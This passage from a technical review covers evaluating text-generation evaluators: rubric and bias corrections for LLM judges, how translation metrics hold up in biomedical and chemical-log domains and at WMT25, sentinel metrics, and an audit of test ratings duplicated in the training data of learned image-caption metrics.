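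Other work suggests that even a simple correction can need more than a few dozen ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted a linear correction for each quality the judge scored. With fewer than about 40 to 80 human-rated items, the correction lowered the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a more flexible neural one. It found the linear correction preferable at 100 ratings and the neural one better on every measure at 1,500.

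### SAJA, a few rubric scores instead of an embedding

*SAJA* (Simple Approach to Judge Alignment; Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embedding with a judge's scores on named criteria. It prompts the judge once per candidate for scores from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, coherence, fluency, safety, engagement and overall quality. A finer version splits these into sub-criteria. A small model, such as a ridge regression or a set of decision trees, then predicts the human rating from the scores.

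With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Spearman's ρ between the judge's overall score and the human ratings in *SummEval* was 0.60. SAJA raised it to 0.74.

| Method | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Same score, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Broad rubric + regression | 0.65–0.67 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.45–0.48 |
| Fine rubric + regression | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

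The figures for the two rubrics cover four kinds of regression and exclude a neural network, which ranked summaries less well. The table separates the effects of rescaling and of adding scores, which a single error figure would combine. Rescaling removes most of the error but cannot improve the ranking, because it keeps the candidates in the same order. The ranking improves because of the extra scores, mostly the finer ones. The four regressions give similar results, so the gain does not depend on which of them is used. However, another table in the paper gives 0.72 for what appears to be the same setup.

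Seven rubric scores need far fewer ratings than 4,096 coordinates. With 20% of the training summaries, about 250, r was already 0.78.

Kola and colleagues compare the 0.74 correlation with a human ceiling of 0.758, the average correlation between one expert's ratings and the mean of the other two experts' ratings. That ceiling is probably too low. If SAJA's target was the average of all three experts' ratings, it contained less noise than an average of two and was easier to predict.

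The evidence is weaker on MT-Bench, which contains human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. SAJA's accuracy rose from 78% to 86%, but only with a linear support vector machine. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and rubric in the paper's comparison did worse than the unaided judge. The appendix describes choosing the model by cross-validation, but the main text presents the support vector machine as the best on accuracy and F1, so part of the gain may come from choosing the model after seeing the results.

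One could write the important criteria into the judge's prompt instead of using regression. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared the two approaches using the same six attributes. Fitting weights to the attributes beat putting them in the prompt by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points across three judges.

### Bridge, a model of how judges deviate from people

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, treat the difference between judges and people as the thing to estimate. Their method, Bridge, assumes that every candidate has a hidden human score Zʰ and that the judge's hidden score is

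Zˡ = βZʰ + γ · X

where X holds known properties of the text, such as length or the amount of bold type. Each coefficient in γ shows how far a property shifts the judge's score relative to what people would give. Fitting takes three steps.

1. For each candidate, obtain the probability of every possible rating from the judge, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking for a rating 50 times.
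2. Convert these probabilities into a single score Zˡ. For yes-or-no ratings, this is log(p/(1 − p)), the same quantity that the BTL judge uses.
3. Fit an ordinal logistic regression to the human ratings, with (Zˡ − γ · X)/β as the predicted human score. The regression places cut-offs along this scale, and each rating corresponds to the interval between two of them.

If β is 1, γ for length is −0.44, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than average, Bridge adds 0.44 to the judge's score. This multiplies the odds of a rating above any given cut-off by e^0.44, or about 1.55.

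Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on BigGen Bench, where people rated 2,780 answers on five levels, and on 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two. With 20 to 320 human labels and no text properties, Bridge predicted ratings more accurately than the raw judges, and its probabilities were better calibrated. But without text properties, the correction only rescales the judge's scores, so the order of the candidates doesn't change. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) found the same for 17 such corrections. Most significantly reduced error, but the median tau with human ratings was 0.450 both before and after correction.

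Adding the same human labels to the judge's prompt as examples helped GPT-4o-mini only slightly. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, however, a judge that saw human-rated examples correlated better with human ratings (0.184) than any rescaled version did. The better method may depend on the judge and the task.

With text properties included, Bridge showed that on both datasets, all six judges gave long answers less credit than people did. Earlier research had mostly reported that LLM judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the fact that they compare individual answers, while the best-known earlier work compared whole systems. The coefficients describe associations, so they do not prove that adding words to an answer would widen the gap.

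Bridge could also take an embedding as X. Maia Polo and colleagues mention this option but see "no clear advantage" in it, and note that it would need enough training data and a penalty.

### New tasks and new judges

Sahoo and colleagues trained and tested each regression on the same dataset, so their results don't show whether a regression transfers to a new task. Weights learned for one judge can't be moved to another, because the coordinates of a Prometheus embedding don't correspond to those of a Llama embedding. Using a separate model to embed both judges' reasons would provide common coordinates, though the judges may still describe the same fault in different words. In one test, a small embedding model with 384 coordinates did about as well as Prometheus's own embeddings on human ratings, and somewhat worse on preferences.

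SAJA's features have the same meaning everywhere, and its scoring prompt stayed the same for summaries and chatbot answers. Kola and colleagues still fitted new weights for each dataset, and the weights differed. Accuracy and coherence mattered most for summaries, while coherence and helpfulness mattered most for chatbot answers. The method also improved every judge they tried, including a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose ρ on *SummEval* rose from 0.62 to 0.70. They refitted the regression for each judge and left transferring weights between judges to future work. Their results therefore support collecting a few hundred ratings for each new task and judge.

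Bridge provides indirect evidence on whether corrections transfer, because its coefficients can be compared across datasets. The correction for length has the same sign on Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold type, but neither effect was significant on BigGen Bench after correction for multiple tests. Within Chatbot Arena, Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences between judges and people on technical questions, though this subset was small. A correction learned from casual conversations could therefore add errors elsewhere. Transfer between judges looks more promising, since all six deviated from people in the same directions, but the sizes of the deviations varied, and Maia Polo and colleagues fitted each judge separately.

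*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) directly tested the transfer of Jury-on-Demand, a system that uses boosted trees to assemble a jury of LLM judges. In one test, the training data left out an entire source of rated summaries, and the system then scored whether those summaries were faithful to their articles. On DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries, its tau was 0.70, compared with 0.69 for the best single judge and 0.64 for a fixed jury, which needs no learned selection. On SummEval, its tau was 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the fixed jury.

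## Tests in new domains: biomedical and chemical translation

Trained translation metrics such as COMET and MetricX learn from the ratings that WMT collects, and WMT then tests them on new ratings of similar text. The organisers of its 2022 metrics competition called such metrics "not only better, but also robust to different domains". Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this claim on biomedical text in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. They suspected that the metrics succeeded partly because the training and test texts were so similar.

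### 25,000 judgments of biomedical translations

Zouhar and colleagues took translations of research abstracts that 21 systems had submitted to WMT's 2021 biomedical competition, in 11 language pairs. Non-native speakers or translation software might have written some of the existing references, so professional translators wrote new ones. Linguists with experience of medical texts then marked errors under the MQM scheme, which gave about 25,000 scored segments. One person rated all the translations of each document, so comparisons within a document could not be distorted by some raters being harsher than others.

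The biomedical texts differed from WMT's in their pattern of errors as well as their vocabulary. Raters found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% of the WMT ones. But the biomedical segments that did contain errors were worse, averaging 7.6 error points against 4.1 for WMT.

Such differences make it misleading to compare a metric's correlation in one domain with its correlation in another. Suppose that a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error. Its Pearson correlation with the true quality is then

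r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of quality among the translations and σ_e that of the metric's error. If σ_e is 1 in both domains but σ_q is 2 in one and 1 in the other, r is 0.89 in one and 0.71 in the other, although the metric is equally accurate in both.

### Gains over word overlap

Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how much each metric's tau exceeded the average tau of three word-overlap metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER) in the same domain. The table gives their segment-level correlations and the resulting gains. Prism, which uses no ratings, scores a candidate by the probability a paraphrasing model assigns it. GEMBA is an LLM judge.

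| Metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| COMET, direct assessments | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET, MQM scores | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
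| GEMBA | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

The metrics trained on WMT ratings lost between a third and all of their gain, while BERTScore and Prism kept most or all of theirs. GEMBA also lost all of its gain, even though nobody had fitted it to WMT ratings. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain this loss because OpenAI had not published the training data of the model behind GEMBA.

Even so, the best version of COMET had the highest correlation on biomedical text, 0.284, ahead of a version of Prism that needs no reference (0.267). A small, fast version of COMET reached 0.182, below BLEU's 0.213.

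Zouhar and colleagues state two assumptions behind their comparison of gains. They assume that overlap metrics work equally well in every domain, because these metrics are not trained on human ratings. They also assume that tau rises linearly with a metric's real quality, since otherwise a gain of 0.1 over a low baseline might not represent the same improvement as a gain of 0.1 over a higher one.

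The reported figures give reason to doubt that overlap metrics perform equally well on WMT and biomedical text. BLEU's tau rose from 0.134 to 0.213 in the move to biomedical text, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The advantage of the COMET version trained on direct assessments therefore drops from 0.175 to 0.071 when BLEU is the only baseline, but rises from 0.169 to 0.184 when TER is. The losses of BLEURT and the MQM version of COMET are better established because they appear with either baseline.

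### Adding biomedical ratings

Zouhar and colleagues also added some of the new ratings to COMET's training data. Tau on the biomedical test set rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. COMET's design can therefore work for biomedical text, and the first 1,000 ratings produced most of the gain. However, the training and test ratings came from the same project, with two to four raters per language pair and the same translation systems, so COMET may have learned these raters' habits and these systems' typical errors as well as the domain.

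To find where the weakness arises, the researchers retrained COMET with different amounts of WMT data. After one pass through the direct assessments, tau was 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. After eight further passes through the MQM scores, the biomedical figure was 0.270, so COMET was weaker on biomedical text from the start rather than gradually getting worse at it. They then trained the underlying language model on more medical text, which improved BERTScore but not COMET, although both used the same model. Someone adapting a learned evaluator to a new field should probably spend money on ratings before looking for a better embedding.

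### Three domains with the same raters and systems

Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that earlier studies changed the translation systems, the raters or the rating conditions along with the domain. Any of these changes could account for a difference in correlation.

They also reanalysed some of the biomedical ratings with a measure that gives credit for ties. It compares translations of the same sentence:

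accuracy = (C + T) / N

C is the number of pairs that the metric and the rater rank in the same order, T is the number tied in both rankings, and N is the total number of pairs. Two metric scores count as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers set to give the highest accuracy.

Ties matter because many biomedical translations are flawless. If 72% of them are, and errors occur independently, both translations in a pair are flawless 52% of the time, so a rule that calls every pair a tie is right at least that often. For Chinese to English, Schmidt and colleagues found that no metric consistently beat this rule. For English to Russian, BLEU beat it by nearly 20 percentage points, though only marginally on WMT news. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that BLEU is well suited to the literal, formulaic wording of biomedical texts. If so, COMET's lead over BLEU could shrink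 in this domain without COMET getting worse.

For their own test, they had six systems translate English texts into German, Korean and Chinese. The texts came from three sources:

- news from WMT's 2023 test set;
- documents of the European Medicines Agency, a collection called Emea;
- log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants, called PharmaChem.

The logs are full of abbreviations and incomplete sentences. They are also private, so language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. For each language, the same people rated all three domains using Error Span Annotation, with at least two raters per translation. The German raters were students with experience in linguistic annotation, and the others were professional translators. The average rating was 84 for news, 81 for Emea and 65 for PharmaChem.

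Schmidt and colleagues tested four trained metrics (xCOMET, MetricX-24, CometKiwi and Remedy, which learns from pairwise preferences) and GEMBA with GPT-4o. The study ran all five without reference translations, so it does not show how BLEU or BERTScore, which need them, would perform on the logs.

### Agreement among raters as the yardstick

The metrics appeared robust when scoring single translations. For English to Chinese, the accuracy of the trained metrics was 0.60 on news and 0.62 on PharmaChem, and Remedy's rose from 0.62 to 0.69. But human ratings of single translations are noisy. On German news, agreement between two raters was only 0.55, slightly lower than Remedy's agreement with them, which was 0.58.

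Averaging several ratings of the same translation reduces noise. The next table shows the effect for German, where news and Emea had four raters.

| Comparison | News | Emea |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average of two raters with average of two others | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Metrics with one rater | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Metrics with average of four raters | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Averaging the ratings improved the raters' agreement with each other by about the same amount in both domains. The metrics' agreement with the raters rose by 0.06 on news but only 0.03 on Emea, so noise in the ratings had made the metrics' weakness on medical text look smaller than it was.

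Schmidt and colleagues then averaged the scores of four metrics, which brought no meaningful improvement. Averaging would have partly cancelled out independent errors, so these metrics must tend to make the same mistakes. This limits what a combined metric can gain from them, however well it weights them.

PharmaChem had only two raters, so the noise was reduced differently, by averaging ratings over groups of translations from the same system. As the groups grew, agreement between raters approached 1, while the best metrics levelled off at about 0.8. The gap grew from 0.04 for single translations to about 0.20 for large groups.

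The system-level results use soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives one p-value for the raters' scores and another for the metric's. The metric receives a credit of

1 − |p_rater − p_metric|

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. If the raters clearly prefer one system (p = 0.01) and the metric is unsure (p = 0.40), the credit is 0.61.

On news, the metrics typically scored between 0.85 and 0.91, close to the raters' agreement with each other. On PharmaChem, the abstract gives 0.78 to 0.83 for the metrics and 0.96 for the raters. Across the three languages in the main text, the metrics reach 0.87 and the raters 1.00. The systems evidently differed more clearly on PharmaChem, which made them easier for people to rank but did not help the metrics. The gap between metrics and raters therefore grew by more than the modest decline in the metrics'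 own scores. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues advise comparing a metric's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with each other in the same domain. Their system-level figures remain uncertain because six systems form only 15 pairs.

### Why the logs cause trouble

The trained metrics scored the logs too low, on average 0.37 standard deviations below the raters after standardization. xCOMET also marked too much text as wrong. On PharmaChem, it marked 80% of the text that raters considered wrong, but they agreed with only 23% of what it marked. Between two raters, both figures were 53%. A metric trained on news probably gives faithful translations of terse log entries low scores because they resemble bad translations.

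A uniform shift like this does not change the ranking within a domain. But it matters to a company that sends every translation below a fixed score to a human editor, because far too many log entries would fall below that score.

Some errors changed the ranking. On the German Emea texts, raters scored the commercial system DeepL well above the open model X-ALMA, with standardized averages of about 0.41 and −1.55. The trained metrics reversed the order, with −1.20 for DeepL and 0.34 for X-ALMA. Schmidt and colleagues did not find this reversal in Korean or Chinese, so it may come more from the German training data than from the domain.

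GEMBA's average scores stayed closer to the raters' in every domain, and Schmidt and colleagues recommend LLM judges for comparing quality between domains. But GEMBA was a poor choice for ranking individual translations, with an accuracy of only 0.47 to 0.48 for German and Korean.

### Classical Chinese and memes

Trained metrics can also do well on text very different from their training data. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, built 1,031 pairs of an English translation and a copy with one planted error, such as "king" for "duke". Another 334 pairs contained only harmless changes. Specialists in Classical Chinese chose the types of error after reviewing translations of 150 passages. Every metric missed some errors, but MetricX-24, trained on ratings of modern languages, did best overall among metrics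 that included BLEU, chrF and GEMBA. As with DEMETR, a metric that detects single planted errors may not rank independent translations well.

In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), three neural metrics that use no reference translation had average correlations near or below zero with human scores for memes translated from Russian. The metrics gave higher scores to literal versions, while the human rater preferred versions based on an analysis of the joke. At first, the metrics scored whole texts and the human rater scored only the meme passages, but the disagreement persisted when the metrics scored the same passages.

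### Sentinel metrics

An evaluator's scores can match human ratings even if it doesn't check whether a translation is correct. Perrella and colleagues introduced sentinel metrics in 2024 to detect benchmarks that rank such evaluators highly. Dilanni and Deutsch describe three of them, all trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022. One receives only the candidate, another only the source, and the third only the reference, so none can compare the candidate's meaning with the source's.

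The source-only sentinel beat BERTScore on pooled translations. It gives all translations of the same sentence the same score, so when comparing them it is correct only on pairs that raters also tied. For the 2024 ratings, its accuracy on these comparisons was 0.429.

The candidate-only sentinel's flaws are harder to detect. It reached 0.517 on the same measure, and its rank among the 2024 metrics varied from 6th to 16th depending on how Dilanni and Deutsch measured agreement. It can score well because fluency is part of quality and because a system that writes awkwardly probably also mistranslates more often. It fails on fluent translations that change the meaning, which are the errors a reader who doesn't know the source language is least likely to notice.

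A useful test of an ordinary metric is therefore how far it outperforms the candidate-only sentinel. Schmidt and colleagues found that GEMBA did no better than the sentinel on single translations in any of the three domains. When they averaged groups of at least six translations, GEMBA led by about 0.08, so noise in the ratings had hidden the value of using the source. The trained metrics' harshness on the logs closely followed the sentinel's, which suggests that their scores also depended on the candidate's wording.

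### Sixteen language pairs at WMT25

The 2025 WMT competition tested evaluators on 16 language pairs, many of them new, including English to Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues report averages for the 14 pairs that had references. The table uses the same two accuracy measures as above. Its last column leaves out translation systems whose developers might have tuned them against metrics.

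| Evaluator | Segment level | System level, all systems | System level, selected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.494 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.193 | 0.509 | 0.495 |

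Tuning accounts for much of the trained metrics' weakness at the system level. Excluding the systems suspected of tuning brought COMET-22 almost level with chrF. The candidate-only sentinel improved most, as one would expect if tuning had taught those systems to produce text that looks good without the source.

Lavie and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for single segments, where YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led. They mention several possible causes, including deliberately difficult source texts, paragraph-length segments and the wider range of languages and quality. The choice of texts may be another. To save human effort, the organisers obtained ratings only for the half of the inputs whose translations differed most according to chrF. This could favour chrF and similar metrics, since it removes the inputs whose translations differ little by their measure.

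The candidate-only sentinel also beat all 12 general-purpose LLM judges on single segments, although GPT-4.1 was the best evaluator of whole systems. Ties probably explain part of the sentinel's lead on segments. The source-only sentinel's score of 0.193 implies that raters tied only about 19% of pairs. A judge that gives round scores ties many more pairs and loses credit for each mismatch with the raters.

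Metrics that compare words or embeddings with a reference depend on the reference's quality. The system-level figure for chrF was 0.152 lower for language pairs with poor references than for pairs with good ones, and the figures for BLEU, BERTScore and YiSi-1 were lower by similar amounts. Several judges that ignore the reference did better on the pairs with poor references, by up to 0.20. A combined metric that relies on overlap scores therefore needs good references in every language where people use it.

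### Wrong languages and shifted scores

New languages also brought errors that were rare in earlier ratings. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, or used standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. Lavie and colleagues tested whether evaluators could identify such disasters, which they defined as translations rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater had an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for COMET-22. For Egyptian Arabic, the human reached 0.98 and no evaluator exceeded 0.84. The source-only sentinel scored 0.76 there, probably by flagging every translation.

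COMET's design makes such failures likely. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, replaced a system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian ones. The average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797, while unrelated but fluent Russian sentences scored 0.463. Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking the language with a separate program and setting the score to zero if the language is wrong.

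COMET also learns how good translations into each language usually are. The average human rating in its training data ranges from 0.51 to 0.91 across language pairs. When the researchers removed the worst-rated quarter of the English–German training examples and retrained COMET, its average score for the same German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Removing the best-rated quarter of the English–Chinese examples lowered the Chinese score from 0.770 to 0.751. A difference in COMET scores between two languages may thus reflect which systems entered past competitions.

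### WMT26

WMT (2026) expanded the evaluation task to 21 language pairs. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) lists Armenian, Kazakh, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi among the new target languages. Depending on the language pair, the reference may be a human translation, a corrected machine translation or an automatic one. Given the 2025 results, the type of reference could matter a good deal for chrF and BERTScore.

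In the official averages from *Hy-MT3*, an LLM judge led on single segments as well, unlike in 2025. The new segment-level measure may have helped the judge, because correlating score differences penalises ties less than pairwise accuracy does. The averages cover only eight language pairs, so they do not show how the evaluators perform on the other 13.

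## An audit of learned caption metrics: test ratings found in the training data

Testing an evaluator on new domains shows how well it handles texts unlike its training data, but a test can mislead if its texts and ratings are already in that data. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found thousands of test ratings for image captions in the training sets of evaluators that other researchers might test on those same ratings. They measured how much this overlap raised the results, then examined what the results measure without the duplicates.

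### Polos, DENEB and Pearl

The audit covers three learned evaluators from Keio University in Japan. All three predict human ratings from the embeddings of pretrained models, and training leaves those models unchanged.

*Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) adapts COMET's design to images. It uses CLIP, a model that gives an image and a fitting description similar vectors, to embed the image, the candidate caption and the reference. A language model supplies a second embedding of each text. As in COMET, the features include the embeddings themselves and their coordinate-by-coordinate differences and products. A small network turns the features into one score per reference, and Polos keeps the highest.

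This is a drawback if one reference mentions only a person and another only a dog, because "a person walking a dog" matches neither fully. *DENEB* (Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura, 2024) therefore processes all references together in a transformer. It also drops the raw vectors and keeps only their differences and products. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pearl, which replaces these two operations with small networks that start by imitating them and change during training. Pearl uses four pretrained models and also works without references.

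Each evaluator came with a new collection of ratings, in which people scored captions on five levels for fluency, relevance and descriptiveness.

| Collection | Evaluator trained on it | Images | Stored ratings | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Polos | 13,691 | 131,020 | 550 |
| Nebula | DENEB | 32,978 | 32,978 (averages) | 805 |
| Spica | Pearl | 75,535 | 333,397 | 2,360 |

Some of these figures need correcting. Zhang and colleagues compared pixels and found that Spica's 75,535 image identifiers refer to only 61,571 different images. Wada and colleagues report about eight raters per caption in Polaris, but 63% of the captions have a single rating, and 99.7% of those ratings are the lowest possible. The other captions have several ratings each, which brings the average to three ratings per caption.

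### The overlap

Matsuda and colleagues built Nebula by extending Polaris, and Spica shares source images with both. File names differ between the collections, so Zhang and colleagues compared the images and captions directly. They counted a test sample as duplicated if the training set contained an image with identical pixels, paired with exactly the same caption and a human score. Each sample holds a single rating in Polaris and Spica, and a caption's average rating in Nebula.

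| Training set | Polaris test samples it contains | Nebula test samples | Spica test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The datasets share ratings as well as captions. In one example, the same eight ratings appear in the same order in the Polaris test set and the Spica training set, and Nebula's training set contains their average. For 96.7% of the captions shared by Spica's training set and the Polaris test set, the average rating is identical in both. An evaluator trained on Spica therefore learns from the Polaris test ratings rather than from separate ratings of the same captions.

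The overlap is 68.4% of test ratings but 32% of test captions, because the duplicated captions have more ratings than the others. The higher figure matters more because researchers compute tau over the ratings.

A looser search that also accepted re-encoded images and captions differing by a few characters raised each of the four large percentages by less than one point. The three older benchmarks have almost no duplicates. Flickr8k-Expert contains the expert ratings that Kane and colleagues used to test NUBIA, and Flickr8k-CF contains yes-or-no judgments from crowd workers about the same photographs. Composite has about 12,000 ratings from 1 to 5, and its captions came from people and two early captioning systems (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, *SPICE*, 2016).

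### Retraining without the duplicates

The obvious experiment is to remove the duplicates, retrain the evaluator and see whether its score drops. But a drop could also mean that the evaluator has lost useful training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two groups of samples within the Polaris test set: duplicated samples, and samples whose image does not occur in the training set at all. Losing useful data should lower the results in both groups, while losing memorised answers should lower them only in the first. The gain specific to duplicates is

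I = (τ_released − τ_deduplicated) on duplicated samples − (τ_released − τ_deduplicated) on unseen images

"Released" means the evaluator trained on the published training set, and "deduplicated" means the same evaluator trained without any sample that occurs in a test set. Deduplication removed 13.7% of Pearl's training data.

As a control, they also trained Pearl on a "matched" set. This set kept the duplicates and instead left out the same number of samples that occurred in no test set, with similar scores and numbers of ratings. They trained every version three times and averaged the results. The table gives differences in tau in points, where one point is 0.01.

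| Polaris test samples | Pearl, released minus deduplicated | Pearl, matched minus deduplicated | DENEB, released minus deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated | +6.45 | +7.37 | +0.92 |
| Unseen image | +1.20 | +0.18 | +0.59 |
| Specific gain I | +5.24 | +7.19 | +0.33 |
| 95% interval for I | 4.08 to 6.42 | 6.09 to 8.31 | −0.10 to 0.76 |

Pearl's gain must come mainly from the duplicates, because the matched set still produces the gain even though it is as small as the deduplicated set. DENEB's gain from the duplicates is below one point and could be zero.

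In a third group of samples, the image appears in the training set, but only with other captions. Pearl's gain there was 0.07 points. This is weak evidence that sharing images is harmless, because 84% of these samples have the lowest score, so most pairs are tied and the rest are easy to order. Among the 958 samples with higher scores, the gain was 2.6 points, about the same as for unseen images (2.2), but the interval is wide, so shared images could still have a small effect.

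If the gain comes from memorising, it should grow with each pass over the training data, or epoch. The next table shows Pearl's tau on the duplicated samples, in points, after each epoch.

| Training set | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 32.3 | 34.6 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Matched | 31.2 | 33.6 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| Deduplicated | 29.5 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

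The gap between training with and without duplicates widened from 2.5 points to 10.4, though the last figure comes from one training run of each kind. On all other Polaris test samples, every version stayed between 56.9 and 57.2 throughout. A lack of useful training data would not explain why the gap grew with every epoch on only the duplicated samples.

The number of epochs probably also explains why the matched set gained more than the released one. Two of the three training runs on the matched set lasted four or five epochs, while all three runs on the released set stopped after three. Training stops based on the validation score, which varied by at most half a point between the epochs of a run, so chance partly determines how much duplicates improve a published result.

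### Cross-fitting

Retraining removes data, and the loss of data has effects of its own. Cross-fitting avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues divided the images of a training set into five parts and trained five models, each without one part. For every duplicated test sample, four of the models had trained on its image and one had not. Their measure is

E = ¼ (τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + τ₄) − τ₀

τ₁ to τ₄ come from the scores of models that had trained on each sample, and τ₀ from the scores of the model that had not. They calculated tau separately for each of the four, because averaging the models' scores first would have raised tau even without memorisation. The approach follows Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, who compared networks trained with and without an example to find out which examples they memorise.

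The table gives E in points for the duplicated samples. The ridge regression and the three-layer network use the same embeddings, which come from a language model and from SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. The Polos network uses CLIP.

| Training set → test set | Ridge regression | Three-layer network | Polos network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula → Polaris | 2.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Spica → Polaris | 2.1 | 8.4 | – |
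| Polaris → Spica | 3.2 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Polaris → Nebula | 5.6 | 21.4 | 10.9 |

On images that were not in the training set, the difference between the models stayed within 0.4 points of zero, as it should.

The network gains more than the ridge regression because it has more capacity to memorize individual ratings. The regression has one weight for each of its 9,984 features. Changing those weights to reproduce one caption's rating also changes the predictions for all the others, and the penalty on large weights further limits such changes. The network has about 25.7 million weights, over 300 for each sample in the Polaris training set, so it can adjust its prediction for one caption while barely changing the rest.

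The gain from duplicates also depends on how often they are repeated. Spica stores a duplicated caption once per rating, so a model trains on it an average of 6.4 times per epoch, while Nebula stores it once. With the learner held fixed, the network gained 8.4 points from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's. DENEB trains on Nebula, which helps explain why it gained so much less than Pearl.

The 21.4 points on Nebula's test set are probably also due to its use of average ratings, since a model that has trained on all of a caption's ratings can come very close to their average. Polaris and Spica contain individual ratings, which differ for the same caption, so no single prediction can match them all.

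### Two abilities in one tau

Removing the duplicates makes the test fairer, but a metric can still get a high tau by giving low scores to captions that obviously do not belong to the image, even if it orders the acceptable captions poorly. About a quarter of the samples in the three recent test sets have the lowest human rating, and most of these have such mismatched captions.

Zhang and colleagues use a version of Kendall's tau designed for ratings with few levels:

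τ = 2(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)/m)

C is the number of pairs that the metric orders as people do, D the number it reverses, n the number of samples and m the number of different human scores. Now divide the samples into n_L with the lowest score and n_A above it. Pairs within the first group are tied and do not count. The remaining pairs either contain one sample from each group or lie entirely within the higher group, so

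C − D = n_L · n_A · (2·AUC − 1) + (C_A − D_A)

AUC is the probability that the metric gives a random caption from the higher group a better score than a random caption with the lowest rating. C_A and D_A count pairs within the higher group. Inserting this into the formula for tau gives

τ = w_det · (2·AUC − 1) + w_rank · τ_A

where τ_A is tau within the higher group and m_A is the number of different scores there. The weights are

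w_det = 2m · n_L · n_A / ((m − 1) · n²)

w_rank = m(m_A − 1) · n_A² / ((m − 1) · m_A · n²)

They depend only on how the human scores are distributed, so they are the same for every metric.

In an invented set of six captions, two are rated 1, two are rated 2 and two are rated 3. Eight pairs test detection, because exactly one caption in each is rated 1. Four pairs test ranking, because they match a caption rated 2 with one rated 3. The formula gives detection a weight of 2/3 and ranking a weight of 1/3.

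| Metric | Detection pairs, right and wrong | Ranking pairs, right and wrong | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 and 0 | 2 and 2 | (8 + 0) / 12 = 0.67 |
| Y | 6 and 2 | 4 and 0 | (4 + 4) / 12 = 0.67 |

Metric X identifies both bad captions but orders the others no better than chance. Metric Y orders the others perfectly but ranks one bad caption above both captions rated 2. Both metrics have the same tau, but Y would be much more useful to a developer choosing between two decent captioning systems.

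On the Polaris test set, the weights are 0.45 for detection and 0.55 for ranking. The best metric has an AUC of 0.967 and a τ_A of about 0.33, so detection contributes 0.42 to its tau and ranking 0.18, which makes detection's share about 70%. That share is 73% for the best metric on Spica's test set, 61% on Composite and 97% on Flickr8k-CF, where almost 90% of the samples have the lowest score.

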